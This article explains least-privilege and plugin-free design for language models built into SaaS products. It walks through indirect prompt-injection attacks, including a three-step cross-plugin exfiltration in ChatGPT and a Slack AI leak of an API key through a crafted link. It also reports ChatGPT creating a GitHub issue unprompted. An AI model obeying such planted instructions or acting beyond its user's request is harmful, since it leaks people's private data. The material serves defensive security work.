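# Least privilege and plugin-free design for language models built into SaaS products

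## What it means to limit an embedded model's privileges and plugins

Least privilege and plugin-free design are two ways to secure a language model that a company has built into its software. Under least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access its current task needs. In a plugin-free feature, the model cannot call services outside the product. Both matter most in software as a service (SaaS), which a vendor runs on its own machines and customers use over the internet. Examples include software for email, chat, sales records and help desks. One SaaS system usually holds the data of many customer organisations, or tenants, and the vendor has to keep each tenant's data separate.

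An embedded model is a language model that a SaaS product uses to provide a feature, such as summarising a thread, answering a question about last quarter's sales or drafting a reply. It works on the product's own data, including private records, and often reads text that strangers wrote. No vendor can predict what the model will do with every text, so much of the security work goes into assessing how much harm a wrong output could do. That depends on what the model can read and what the product does with its output, both of which the vendor controls.

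### From the click to the screen

In a help-desk product, for example, a support worker opens a long ticket and clicks "Summarise". The browser sends the product's server a request with the worker's login session and the ticket number. The server checks that the worker may see the ticket, then fetches it from the database, including the customer's messages, colleagues' internal notes and perhaps the text of attachments. Up to this point, the request resembles an ordinary page load.

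The server then builds a prompt, the text sent to the model, by joining the vendor's instructions (summarise this ticket in five lines, keep a neutral tone) to the ticket. The model, which may run on another company's machines, returns text to the product. Ordinary code in the product may then display that text as plain characters, render it with links that the worker can click and images that the browser loads automatically, or save it to a record.

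If the vendor has given the model tools, the output may also be a request to run one. A tool is any function that the surrounding software can run at the model's request, such as a search, a record update or an email. The model only writes the function's name and the values to pass, and the software runs the function. In many designs, the result goes back to the model, which then selects the next call, a process called chaining.

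Larger features have more parts, and ordinary code can refuse a request at every boundary between them. In security guidance on one such chat feature, Microsoft lists the chat service, a routing service, a conversation service, the model and a document-search service as separate assets. It advises vendors to enforce least privilege on the model's access to the systems behind it.

### Instructions and data in one text

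The customer who filed the ticket wrote much of that prompt. If the ticket contains an instruction to do something other than summarise, the model may follow it. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads for someone else. An injection here would be indirect because an outsider writes the ticket and the support worker clicks the button to summarise it.

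Language models are useful because they follow instructions in the text they receive, and *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) traces the weakness to this same behaviour. Everything in the prompt reaches the model as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments it processes), so it cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its source. Willison, a software developer, coined the term prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and unsafe code passes them on as part of a query. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's value separately, so that the database never treats the value as a command. Prompts have no equivalent safeguard. A vendor can label the ticket as untrusted, and a developer can train a model to give such text less weight, but the separation then depends on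 learned behaviour that varies from run to run.

Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users coax a model into saying something that embarrasses its vendor. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss the problem, since a user who coaxes out a rude answer hurts nobody else. In the ticket example, though, the user is the victim. Some products claim to filter out 95 percent of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. His post offers no measurements of its own, and the tests that researchers ran between 2024 and 2026 are better evidence of how often attacks succeed. But whatever the rate, an attacker who can rephrase and try again needs only one success.

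Designers therefore plan for a model that has already followed instructions it should have ignored. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, took this position in its 2026 list for language-model applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP recommends that designers of the surrounding system assume an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and that they limit what the model may do and what its outputs may reach.

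An SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP reports OWASP's advice that developers should assume outsiders can discover the vendor's hidden instructions and tool descriptions. Developers should keep credentials out of this text and should not rely on it alone to control who may do what. For example, a database query that returns only the current tenant's tickets limits what the model can reveal, while a line in the prompt forbidding it to mention other tenants' tickets is only a request that it may not follow.

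### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describes the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from accidents, errors and attacks, so the designer need not know in advance which will occur. The principle suits language models because a model that has made a mistake can look the same from outside as one that has been manipulated.

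Two definitions in the paper's glossary closely fit embedded models. A permission is a particular form of access, so permission to read is separate from permission to write. Confinement means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that the program cannot release it. A vendor needs confinement when it passes tickets to a model it cannot fully inspect, because the model must see each ticket without sending its contents anywhere but the worker's screen.

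A program can misuse its legitimate privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had allowed the compiler (the program that translates users' code) to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

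Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who invoked it, and could not specify which one it meant to use for a given write. The compiler could have refused to write to any file in that directory, but some users had good reason to write there. It could have refused the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too. Tymshare's programmers added a way for a program to switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy instead proposed the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and authorises access to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the output file, so a user with no rights over the billing file could not choose it as the output.

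Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) applies the story to AI agents, meaning models that call tools, and predicts that they will create more such deputies. The parallel holds, but one difference matters for SaaS. Hardy's troublemaker ran the program, while in the help desk an honest employee runs the feature and the troublemaker is a stranger whose text is in the ticket.

Many vendors rely on permission inheritance, which gives the model the same permissions as the user who invokes it. This stops users from exceeding their own permissions, which was the problem at Tymshare, but the stranger's text can still cause the model to act with the employee's permissions.

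### What a designer can limit

A vendor can narrow four things: what the model reads, what it changes, where its output can go, and whose identity it uses.

In most attacks on confidentiality, the model must first read the sensitive data, because a manipulated output can reveal only what reached the model. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025) gives the example of a shopping assistant that recommends products, which may need to read the products table but should have access to no other. Splunk documents a much stricter setting for an AI assistant. Its default tier gives the model only the number of results and the time the query took, so the assistant cannot answer questions about the values in those results.

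Limits on what a model can change work best when the system that holds the records enforces them. If the model's database account can only select rows, the database will reject a request to delete them, whatever prompted it. Narrow tools also limit what the model can do. If a feature has to write a file, OWASP recommends a function that only writes that kind of file over a general command line, through which the model could run any command.

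The destination of the output is easier to overlook because a summary on a screen does not look like a transmission. An outbound channel is any route by which model output can reach an outsider, and Willison includes web requests, images and clickable links. A web address can contain data, which the server receives when a browser loads an image from that address or a person clicks a link to it. Vendors can close this channel by displaying output as plain text, or narrow it by allowing only links and images that point to addresses they trust.

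A feature's privileges also depend on whose identity it acts under, which may be the vendor's service account or the user who invoked it. OWASP warns against an extension that reads one user's documents through an account with access to everyone's. A feature that connects to another service usually holds an access token, a credential that lets it act there on behalf of a user or organisation. Services commonly issue these tokens through the OAuth standard, and each token has a scope that limits what it permits, such as reading mail but not sending it. Anyone who obtains a token can do whatever its scope allows, even without using the model.

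However a vendor limits the model, the check on its actions belongs outside it. OWASP advises implementing authorisation in the downstream systems and validating every request against policy there, rather than relying on the model to decide whether an action is allowed.

### Three meanings of "no plugins"

A plugin is a tool that an outside service supplies or that connects to one. Vendors also sell the same thing as a connector, extension, action or MCP server, the last after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for attaching tools to models. Because the vocabulary is loose, a vendor who promises "no plugins" may mean any of the following:

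- The model can call no outside services. It may still search the product's tickets or update a record. This is the sense that "plugin-free" has from here on.
- The model has no tools at all. The server fetches the data beforehand, the model receives text and returns text.
- The model cannot chain. It may make a call, but the result does not come back to it for a further choice within the same request.

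A feature can satisfy one of these and fail the others. An assistant with no outside services may still search tickets, read the results and then update a customer's record, so a malicious ticket can influence the update. An assistant with one web plugin and no chaining can still send out private data in its single request. A model with no tools can leak data through a link in its answer, a type of channel researchers demonstrated in Slack AI in 2024.

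Chained tool calls should have a separate limit because the text each tool returns becomes part of the prompt from which the model chooses its next call. OWASP lists an earlier call to a malicious or compromised extension among the triggers of harmful actions. Each outside plugin adds another source of text that the vendor does not control and another place where data can go. The ChatGPT plugins of 2023 and 2024 showed that the possible leak paths multiply as users connect more plugins.

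### A ticket summariser in three versions

Three versions of the help-desk feature serve as a running example. In version A, the one from the walk-through, the server fetches one ticket, the model has no tools, and the product shows the answer as plain text. Version B is more useful because its model can search every ticket the worker is allowed to see and report, for example, that three other customers had the same fault. It shows formatted text with links to those tickets. Version C adds three plugins to version B, for the worker's email, the web and a file-storage service. It could find the fault, look up the manufacturer's notice, save a report and email the customer.

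| Version | What it can read | What it can change | Where it can send |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The one open ticket, including internal notes | Nothing | The worker's screen, as plain text |
| B | Every ticket that the worker may see | Nothing | The worker's screen, and any outside address in a link that the worker clicks |
| C | All of B, the worker's mailbox and files, and public web pages | Mail and stored files | All of B, and anyone reachable by email, web request or shared file |

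Suppose the same hostile ticket arrives at A, B and C. In A it can corrupt the summary, so the worker may read that an open case is closed or see a false telephone number. But the prompt contains no other customer's data, and the text has no way to leave the product. The product must also not turn web addresses in the summary into live links, or A will have part of B's problem. In B the ticket can make the model search other tickets and put what it finds into a link, which the attacker then needs the worker to click. In C the model can read the mailbox through one plugin and send its contents through another, without a click unless the vendor requires one.

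B can pass one customer's data to another party, even though it can't change anything and calls no outside service. A vendor could still truthfully describe it as read-only and plugin-free.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Versions B and C have all three, which lets an attacker make the system read private data and send it out. Version A is exposed to untrusted content and has some private data in the internal notes, but it cannot send data out. Willison's post lists seventeen products and features in which people had reported this kind of attack, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub's official MCP server and GitLab's Duo chatbot in the weeks before he wrote. These are mostly researchers' reports, so they show that the attack works on commercial products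 but not how often criminals use it.

Willison reports that vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. That route is often the easiest part of the trifecta to remove, since a summariser with no private data or no incoming messages would have little to summarise. Counting plugins is not enough to assess the risk, because one plugin can supply the whole trifecta. In the GitHub case, a single server could read public issues that anyone may file, read private code repositories, and publish through pull requests (proposed code changes).

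The trifecta should be used only to test for the risk of data theft. An assistant that reads tickets from strangers and can delete records is dangerous even when every outbound channel is closed, and so is a misleading summary.

### OWASP's three excesses and their rise up the list

OWASP uses the broader term excessive agency for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. The term covers damage from any cause, including a model misinterpreting an innocent request. A model has excessive functionality when its tools can do more than the task requires, such as when a document reader can also delete documents or a plugin from a trial was never removed. It has excessive permissions when its tools have rights in other systems that they don't need, and excessive autonomy when it can take high-impact actions without an independent check.

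OWASP uses a mailbox example to distinguish limits on a model's functions, permissions and autonomy. A developer wants an assistant to summarise incoming email and picks a plugin that can both read and send messages. A hostile email induces the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The attack would have failed if the plugin had no sending function, if its token allowed only reading, or if the user had to review each message and press "send".

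Any of these breaks the attack on its own, but some are more reliable than others. The read-only token works even if the plugin has a bug, because the mail service rejects any attempt to send. The approval step depends on an employee reading the hundredth draft as carefully as the first. Limiting how many messages the plugin can send per hour would only reduce the damage, which is how OWASP classifies it.

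OWASP's 2023 list had a separate entry for plugins, *LLM07*, "Insecure Plugin Design". It described plugins that the model calls automatically, that the application can't control during execution, and that often accept free text without checking it. Its examples are mostly design flaws, such as a plugin that accepts raw database commands or one that treats everything the model sends as the user's own request. The remedies included strict typed inputs, least-privilege access control and manual confirmation for sensitive actions. The entry addressed people who build plugins, and OWASP covered the use of third-party plugins under supply-chain risks.

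Excessive Agency was already a separate entry in 2023, ranked eighth. The 2025 list ranks it sixth and has no plugin entry, so plugins now fall under Excessive Agency, which uses the general term "extensions". The emphasis also shifted from whether a plugin handles its inputs safely to whether the model should have the plugin at all. Even an email plugin with no flaws will send an attacker's message if a manipulated model calls it to do so and nothing else intervenes.

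Excessive Agency ranks third in OWASP's August 2026 list, behind prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. OWASP had changed its ranking method, and OWASP (2026) says the team tested expert opinion against "thousands" of real incidents. The exact figures come from press and vendor accounts. Cyber Security News reports 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and repositories of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the same total. Cyber Security News also reports that the practitioner vote carried roughly 75 percent of the weight. Incident data made up the rest, which ReversingLabs describes as enough to move an entry by a tier where opinion and evidence differ widely, but too little for imperfect data to rewrite the list.

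The two kinds of evidence disagreed most about prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten if ranked on raw incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent injection, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried it, and the list doesn't show which explanation is correct. Excessive Agency has firmer support. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, called it the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly, in a statement that accompanied OWASP's release. The categories also overlap. An email that tricks an assistant into forwarding a mailbox is both prompt injection and excessive agency, so the counts depend partly on how someone classified such cases.

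### What buyers have begun to ask

Some customers now put these questions to vendors before they sign. American universities use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), a security questionnaire that companies fill in once and can share with any institution. According to EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*, higher education leaders created it with Internet2, REN-ISAC and EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology. Version 4, released in February 2025, added AI questions written by community volunteers, according to EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT 4* (2025). The University of Massachusetts system requires a completed HECVAT from every supplier whose product contains AI or machine learning.

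According to SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), a guide by a company that sells assessment software, the questionnaire's AI section has 32 questions and opens only for vendors that have AI features or plan to add them within twelve months. Its language model questions cover default limits on the model's privileges, the boundaries between the model, data sources and plugins, human control over high-impact actions, and restrictions on chained calls. A vendor that answers "no" must explain what it does instead.

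Two questions in the HECVAT questionnaire match this subject almost exactly. According to *Default AI Permission Restrictions*, a page in the independent guide HECVAT Pro, one is whether the model starts with minimal permissions and gains more only for a specific need. The other, according to the guide's *Limiting Multiple LLM Plugin Calls*, is whether the vendor prevents one user request from setting off a chain of AI tools. The guide marks both as critical. It also claims, without evidence, that most legitimate uses need at most two or three plugin calls.

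A buyer who receives a "yes" to both questions still needs to know more, because the question about chained calls covers only the third meaning of "no plugins". The vendor of version B could answer "yes" if its model makes one search per request, and so could the vendor of version C if it capped each request at a single call. The university would still not know whether the product displays links to outside addresses, or whose access token the email plugin holds.

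## ChatGPT plugins, 2023–2024: outside services called in one conversation

In March 2023 OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT, which let its model call services run by other companies. The first partners included Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Zapier, whose product links thousands of other applications. ChatGPT is a general assistant rather than a help desk feature, but plugins gave it the same structure as version C of the ticket summariser. One model chose among several outside services that supplied text and accepted requests.

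### How ChatGPT called a plugin

A plugin consisted of a manifest and a specification, and both relied on plain English. The manifest gave the plugin's name, its login method and two descriptions of its purpose, one for the user and one for the model. The specification listed the requests that the plugin developer's server accepted and the data each one needed.

*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) traces a call from start to finish. When a user enabled a plugin, ChatGPT added the plugin's description and list of requests to the prompt. After the user typed a message, the model used the descriptions to determine whether a plugin would help, picked a request and filled in the values. ChatGPT sent the request to the developer's server, sometimes with details the user had not typed, such as country and state. The server's reply entered the conversation, and the model either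 answered the user or made another call.

All the enabled plugins shared that conversation. Because the model read everything in it before each call, one plugin's description or reply could affect whether the model called another plugin and what it sent. An email plugin received the same kind of request whether the user or a web page had asked for it, which is the confused deputy problem Hardy described in his compiler example.

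An enabled plugin could change ChatGPT's answers even when the user didn't use it. The description of AMZPRO, which helped people write Amazon product listings, contained an instruction to reply in English. Iqbal and colleagues enabled AMZPRO and, without using it, asked ChatGPT a question in Urdu. ChatGPT normally answers in the language of the question, but it answered in English for the rest of the session. This instruction did no harm, but a malicious developer could have put a harmful one in the same place.

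Before launch, OpenAI's testers found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent email and misuse the information they received. OpenAI blocked internet access for its own code-running plugin and limited its web browser to GET requests, the kind that fetch a page. It said this limit reduced certain risks but did not eliminate them. Even a GET request can send data out in the address it requests.

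### Cross-plugin request forgery

In May 2023, security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated how a web page read through one ChatGPT plugin could trigger another. He writes in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* that he first noticed the effect with Expedia's plugin. After reading a page that contained a request for a search, ChatGPT searched for flights with no further input from the user. An unwanted flight search does little damage, so he looked for a plugin with access to private data. Zapier's could read a user's mail, Google Drive and Slack once the user had authorised it.

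The attack moved data in three calls:

1. The user asks ChatGPT to read a web page through WebPilot, a browsing plugin, and the page contains the attacker's instructions.
2. The model calls Zapier's plugin, gets the user's latest email and summarises it.
3. The model adds the summary to a web address on the attacker's server and calls WebPilot to fetch that address, which delivers the summary.

WebPilot brought in the attacker's instructions and sent out the private data, which Zapier supplied. Neither plugin had to be malicious or broken, since fetching pages and reading mail were their advertised functions. The attacker could use a website owned by someone else, as long as they controlled some of its text. Rehberger named the attack after cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send commands elsewhere with the visitor's authority, for example to change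 the firewall settings on a home router. Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working demonstration he had seen of prompt injection taking private data out through ChatGPT plugins. A single demonstration does not show how often such an attack would succeed.

Zapier responded quickly by requiring the user to confirm the action while logged in. Embrace The Red stresses the login because an attacker who controls the model could also get it to open a confirmation link inside the chat, so the approval had to happen where the model could not act.

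Rehberger then looked at how many other plugins might have the problem. According to Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, 51 of the 445 plugins that OpenAI had approved used OAuth, which suggested that they acted on a user's behalf. He sampled a few of the 51 and found more that were open to the same attack. Through one of them, Chat with Code, a malicious web page could make all of a user's private GitHub repositories public. OpenAI had said in its published rules that it would reject plugins that acted without asking the user to confirm, but Chat with Code was in the store. Rehberger says he contacted OpenAI at least four times about such flaws, with little or no response.

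A Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue unprompted while Chat with Code and a link-reading plugin were both enabled. The story reached the front page of Hacker News, and OpenAI removed Chat with Code a few hours later, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*. The incident was apparently an accident, which would make it a case of what OWASP calls excessive agency with no attacker involved.

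### What the plugins in the store could do

Rehberger had looked for one kind of attack, but Iqbal and colleagues tried to map all the ways in which plugins, users and the platform could harm each other. They listed possible attacks from earlier research on phones, browsers and smart-home devices, then added new ones by working through what each party could do. They checked the list against 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023 and a few later ones, revising it as they went. They read each plugin's manifest and specification, and installed and used those that looked risky.

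| What an attacker could aim for | Plugins with the capability | An example from the store |
|---|---|---|
| Collect users' data | 35 | PDF Exporter received whole conversations, including a password typed in a test |
| Take over a user's account elsewhere | 27 | Two developers listed an identical plugin named Upskillr |
| Capture all requests on a topic | 14 | Expedia's description claimed every travel question |
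| Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 | Jio received shopping requests from users who had named Tira |
| Take over the ChatGPT session | 6 | AMZPRO set the language of replies |
| Take over a user's machine | 2 | AutoInfra1 asked for login access to users' servers |

The researchers did not mount attacks, so these figures count plugins that had a risky capability and do not measure intent. PDF Exporter, for example, had to receive a conversation to turn it into a PDF. A plugin can also appear in several rows, so the rows cannot be added to find the share of the store that was dangerous.

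The rows about topics and other plugins' requests are relevant to chaining. Expedia used its plugin description to tell the model, partly in capital letters, to use the plugin for any travel query. When the researchers installed it beside two competitors, Trip.com and Klook, ChatGPT sent their travel questions to Expedia without asking which plugin they preferred. This looks more like aggressive marketing than an attack, but as with Rehberger's web page, it worked because text from one outside party determined where the user's request went.

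OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. Iqbal and colleagues answered that the issues put users and plugins at risk as well. They also learned that at least one plugin developer had reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and that OpenAI had not fixed it.

### How attackers could have got in through installation

Researchers at Salt Labs, part of the security company Salt Security, found a different class of flaw. Their three attacks all exploited the process of installing a plugin or linking an account to it, and none depended on misleading the model.

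The most general flaw was in ChatGPT itself. To install a plugin, a user visited the plugin's website and approved a code, which ChatGPT then accepted. According to a report carried by Vulners, ChatGPT did not check that the user had started the installation. An attacker could therefore begin installing their own plugin and get someone else to complete it. According to SecurityWeek, the victim's messages, including any passwords, could then go to the attacker's plugin.

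A flaw in PluginLab, a framework that many developers used to build plugins, was worse for those it affected. PluginLab did not properly verify who was asking for access, so an attacker who supplied another person's user ID could obtain a code that represented that person, without the victim clicking anything. Salt demonstrated this with AskTheCode, a plugin that connected ChatGPT to GitHub. The remaining flaw, in several plugins including Charts by Kesem AI, let an attacker divert a login credential to themselves if the victim clicked a crafted link.

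Salt found the first of these problems in June 2023 and published its findings in March 2024, after the companies had fixed them. TechTarget reports that the researchers saw no sign of exploitation, and the OECD's register of AI incidents accordingly classes the case as a hazard in its entry *Critical Security Flaws in ChatGPT Plugins Exposed User Data and Accounts* (2024). Still, each plugin that linked to an account added a login system that could have flaws and that users could not inspect. In 2025, attackers did obtain such credentials when they stole access tokens from Salesloft's Drift chat product.

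### Counting the leak paths

Rehberger's attack used all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. If a feature has u sources of untrusted text, p private data stores and o outbound channels, and the model can chain calls among them freely, an attacker has up to u × p × o combinations to try.

The ticket summariser shows how quickly this grows. For simplicity, the count below assumes that only colleagues write the stored files, so the file plugin adds a private store and a way to share files outside the company, but no untrusted text. The last row adds a fourth plugin, for a chat service that the company shares with outside guests. This plugin adds untrusted messages, private conversations and a way to send messages out.

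| Feature | Untrusted sources (u) | Private stores (p) | Outbound channels (o) | Leak paths, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Version B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B with the email plugin | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| B with email and web | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Version C (email, web, files) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 36 |
| C with the chat plugin | 4 | 4 | 5 | 80 |

Adding the chat plugin raises the number of paths from 36 to 80. A vendor who reviewed the plugin by itself would examine only one of the 44 new paths, in which a hostile chat message causes the model to read private chats and post them to an outsider. The other 43 combine something in the chat service with something that was already there, such as a web page that causes the model to send private chats out by email.

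If every plugin adds to all three quantities, the number of leak paths grows roughly with the cube of the number of plugins. This is slower than the exponential growth that *Trivial Trojans* (2025), a paper on data theft through connected services, claims as servers are added. If any of the three quantities is zero, there are no leak paths, so Version A has none however many private notes it reads.

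Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, give some evidence that real tools fit these roles. They examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers for the ability to bring in outside text, read private data or send data over the network. They judged 1,062 of the tools usable in an attack of this kind, and 370 of the servers, or 27 percent, offered at least one. They point out that a tool that fetches web pages cannot read a user's files, but an attacker can reach the files by combining it with a tool that can. The census covers servers listed in public directories, and any one assistant connects to only a few of them.

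A path count is still a poor measure of risk. It gives the same weight to a web page that anyone can write as to a ticket form that requires a customer account, and the same weight to a leaked lunch order as to a leaked password-reset email. It also treats paths as separate when they share defences or weaknesses. In version C, a reliable approval step on outgoing email would cover all nine paths that end in email. A model that follows hostile text from one source will probably follow it from another. Eighty paths are not eighty times as dangerous as one, and version B's single path may be the one that an attacker uses. The count does show how much a vendor has to check after adding a plugin.

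### From plugins to MCP

OpenAI stopped new conversations with plugins on 19 March 2024 and ended existing ones on 9 April, according to the notice *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins* on its developer forum. In a statement quoted by KnowTechie, OpenAI cited the popularity of GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users could build. It did not give security as the reason. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier said that plugins lacked "product market fit", according to Gizmodo.

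GPTs could still call outside services through Actions, a feature Iqbal and colleagues describe as similar in structure to plugins. But users could no longer combine services so freely. In *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins*, Timms (2026) recalls that people used to chain three plugins in one conversation, whereas each GPT was isolated from the others. Timms, who co-founded Drag, a company that sells a shared inbox with an MCP server, considers this a loss. The change probably improved security, though unintentionally.

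Chaining returned with the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (November 2024) presented MCP as an open standard to replace the separate connections that developers had to build for each data source. A company that wants assistants to use its product runs an MCP server, which lists its tools and carries out requests. Any assistant that supports the protocol can connect. OpenAI adopted MCP in 2025, and Timms lists HubSpot, Salesforce, Asana and Atlassian among the business products with ChatGPT connectors in 2026. Zapier replaced the successor to its old plugin with an MCP server that offers more than 40,000 actions across more than 9,000 applications.

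OpenAI also brought back the name "plugin" in July 2026, when it replaced its App Directory with Plugin Directory. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin is now a package that may contain several connected services and written instructions for using them, and ChatGPT uses installed plugins automatically when they seem relevant.

The names have changed more than the way text flows between the model and outside services. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) notes that an MCP server describes its tools in natural language and that the model reads those descriptions as trusted context. The tools' results return to the same context. According to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, ChatGPT has since May 2026 also read general instructions that a server supplies on connection, which occupy the same position as AMZPRO's description did in 2023.

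Padilla, an independent researcher, also measured how carefully people run these servers. A scanning company had found more than 21,000 of them on the public internet by May 2026. He confirmed 640 in July and tested 414, of which 91.8 percent did not use OAuth. He found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. These results don't establish how secure the connectors of large SaaS companies are. Of the servers he had confirmed in one round, 41.6 percent were gone three days later, which suggests that many were experiments, and a server that only offers public documents may not need a login. Still, the figures show that a customer can infer little about a service's security from the fact that it "supports MCP".

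### The makers' case, and the flaws that fixes leave behind

OpenAI first argued that plugins would make language models more useful. By itself, a model can draw only on its training data, which is out of date and the same for everyone, and can only produce text. Plugins could be its "eyes and ears" and could carry out limited actions when a user explicitly asked. OpenAI also argued that plugins had a safety advantage over closed systems, because answers that refer to outside sources are easier to check.

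The makers also point to open standards, review and consent. A shared protocol lets a SaaS vendor build one connection that works with several assistants, as Timms says his company did for ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI reviews some plugins and gives them a badge, but tells customers that the badge does not replace their own security review. Consent has improved most since 2023. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes settings that range from asking every time to allowing all actions, and warns that the last is riskier. The protocol does not require any of this. *Trivial Trojans* found that MCP's documentation only recommends permission prompts, so an assistant could run every call without asking the user.

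Many of the plugin flaws of 2023 and 2024 were implementation errors. ChatGPT should have checked who started an installation, PluginLab should have verified its users, and OpenAI should have enforced its own rule on confirmation and caught duplicate listings. None of these fixes would make plugins less useful, and companies have made several of them.

Cross-plugin request forgery is harder to classify. Even if every login check had worked and every plugin had been honest, the web page could still have reached the mailbox, because WebPilot's output went to a model that could also call Zapier. This could also be considered a design error, since Iqbal and colleagues proposed an alternative in which each plugin runs in its own sandbox and information passes between sandboxes under defined rules, as browsers do with websites. But such rules would have to limit which plugin's output can influence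 which call, and that influence is what makes chaining useful. The flaw therefore comes from unrestricted chaining in a shared conversation, and a vendor can reduce it only by giving up some of the freedom to combine services.

Per-call consent gives up less, but its protection depends on which calls require approval. Rehberger's attack consisted of three reads, first of a page, then an email, then another page. A setting that asks only before changes would have allowed all three, unless it treated the last fetch as a transmission. Private data can also shape a query that leaves the conversation when no attacker is present, because ChatGPT may use information from a connected app to inform its web searches, according to OpenAI's help page.

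As MCP spreads, a SaaS vendor has to decide whether to open its service to its customers' assistants, as well as what to connect to its own embedded model. A help-desk company can keep its summariser free of plugins and still publish an MCP server for those assistants. The assistants can then draw on its tickets, which contain both untrusted text and private data, alongside other services that the company did not choose and can't see. The company can still limit what its server returns and which actions it accepts, and it can require a logged-in person to confirm sensitive actions, as Zapier did.

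## Slack AI, 2024: a read-only assistant that could leak private messages

Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat service, built its first AI assistant without any of these outside connections. Slack AI summarised channels and answered questions about a company's messages, which did not require the model to change records or call another company's service. In August 2024, researchers showed that it could still leak a private message to someone with no right to read it.

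### How Slack built the assistant

Slack's *How We Built Slack AI To Be Secure and Private* sets out four principles. Customer data never leaves Slack's trust boundary (the systems Slack controls). Slack does not train language models on customer data. The assistant works only with data the requesting user can already see, and it meets the same security and compliance requirements as the rest of Slack.

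The first principle ruled out the usual arrangement of sending prompts to the model maker's own service. Slack also holds a US government security authorisation, FedRAMP Moderate, that requires customer data to stay inside the authorised boundary. But most makers of leading models would not let other companies run a copy themselves. Amazon Web Services acted as an intermediary, hosting the model in a private network where Slack controls the data and the model's maker cannot see it.

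To follow the second principle, Slack used ready-made models with retrieval-augmented generation. Slack's own code finds the relevant messages and puts them in the prompt, and the model keeps nothing after it answers. Slack had decided that it could not give strong enough guarantees against leaks between workspaces (each customer's separate area) if it trained a model on customers' messages. This design protects well against leaks between customers, because a model cannot repeat another company's messages if it never received them.

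To follow the third principle, Slack's code fetches messages using the requesting user's access control list, which records what that person may open. The code reuses the software that already displays channels and search results, and Slack says this was not technically hard. Only the person who asked sees the answer. Slack does not store search answers or conversation summaries on disk. When a company's data-loss rules remove a message, Slack invalidates any stored summary that drew on it.

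This design almost completely restricts two of the four things a vendor can narrow. The assistant changes nothing, and it acts as the user instead of through an account with access to everyone's messages. Slack also limits what the model reads, but less than the principle suggests, because what a user "can already see" includes every public channel in the workspace, even those the user has never joined or heard of.

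Slack only partly controlled where the output could go. It kept the data from the model's maker and the answer from other users, but the answer could contain a working link to any address on the internet. Slack's post doesn't discuss links or prompt injection.

### Four movements of data

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack by an ordinary workspace member. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors AI at its customers' suppliers, so it has an interest in such findings, but it published screenshots of each stage.

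The victim had stored an API key, a password that one program uses to access another, in a private channel with no other members. The attacker could not open that channel, but created a public one, also with no other members, and posted instructions for the model there. When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, the search found both messages. The model followed the attacker's instructions and replied with an apparent error and a link to log in again, with the key in the link's address.

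| What moved | From | To | Why Slack or the browser allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's instructions | The attacker | A public channel | Members may create public channels and post in them |
| The instructions and the private key | Two channels | One prompt | The victim may read both messages |
| The key, inside a link | The model | The victim's screen | The victim may read the key |
| The link's address | The victim's browser | The attacker's server | Users may open links to outside sites |

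Every row is consistent with the access rules. The attacker never read the private channel, and the victim saw only what they had permission to see. The model needed no plugin or tool, because Slack's code ran the search and the victim's browser sent the data.

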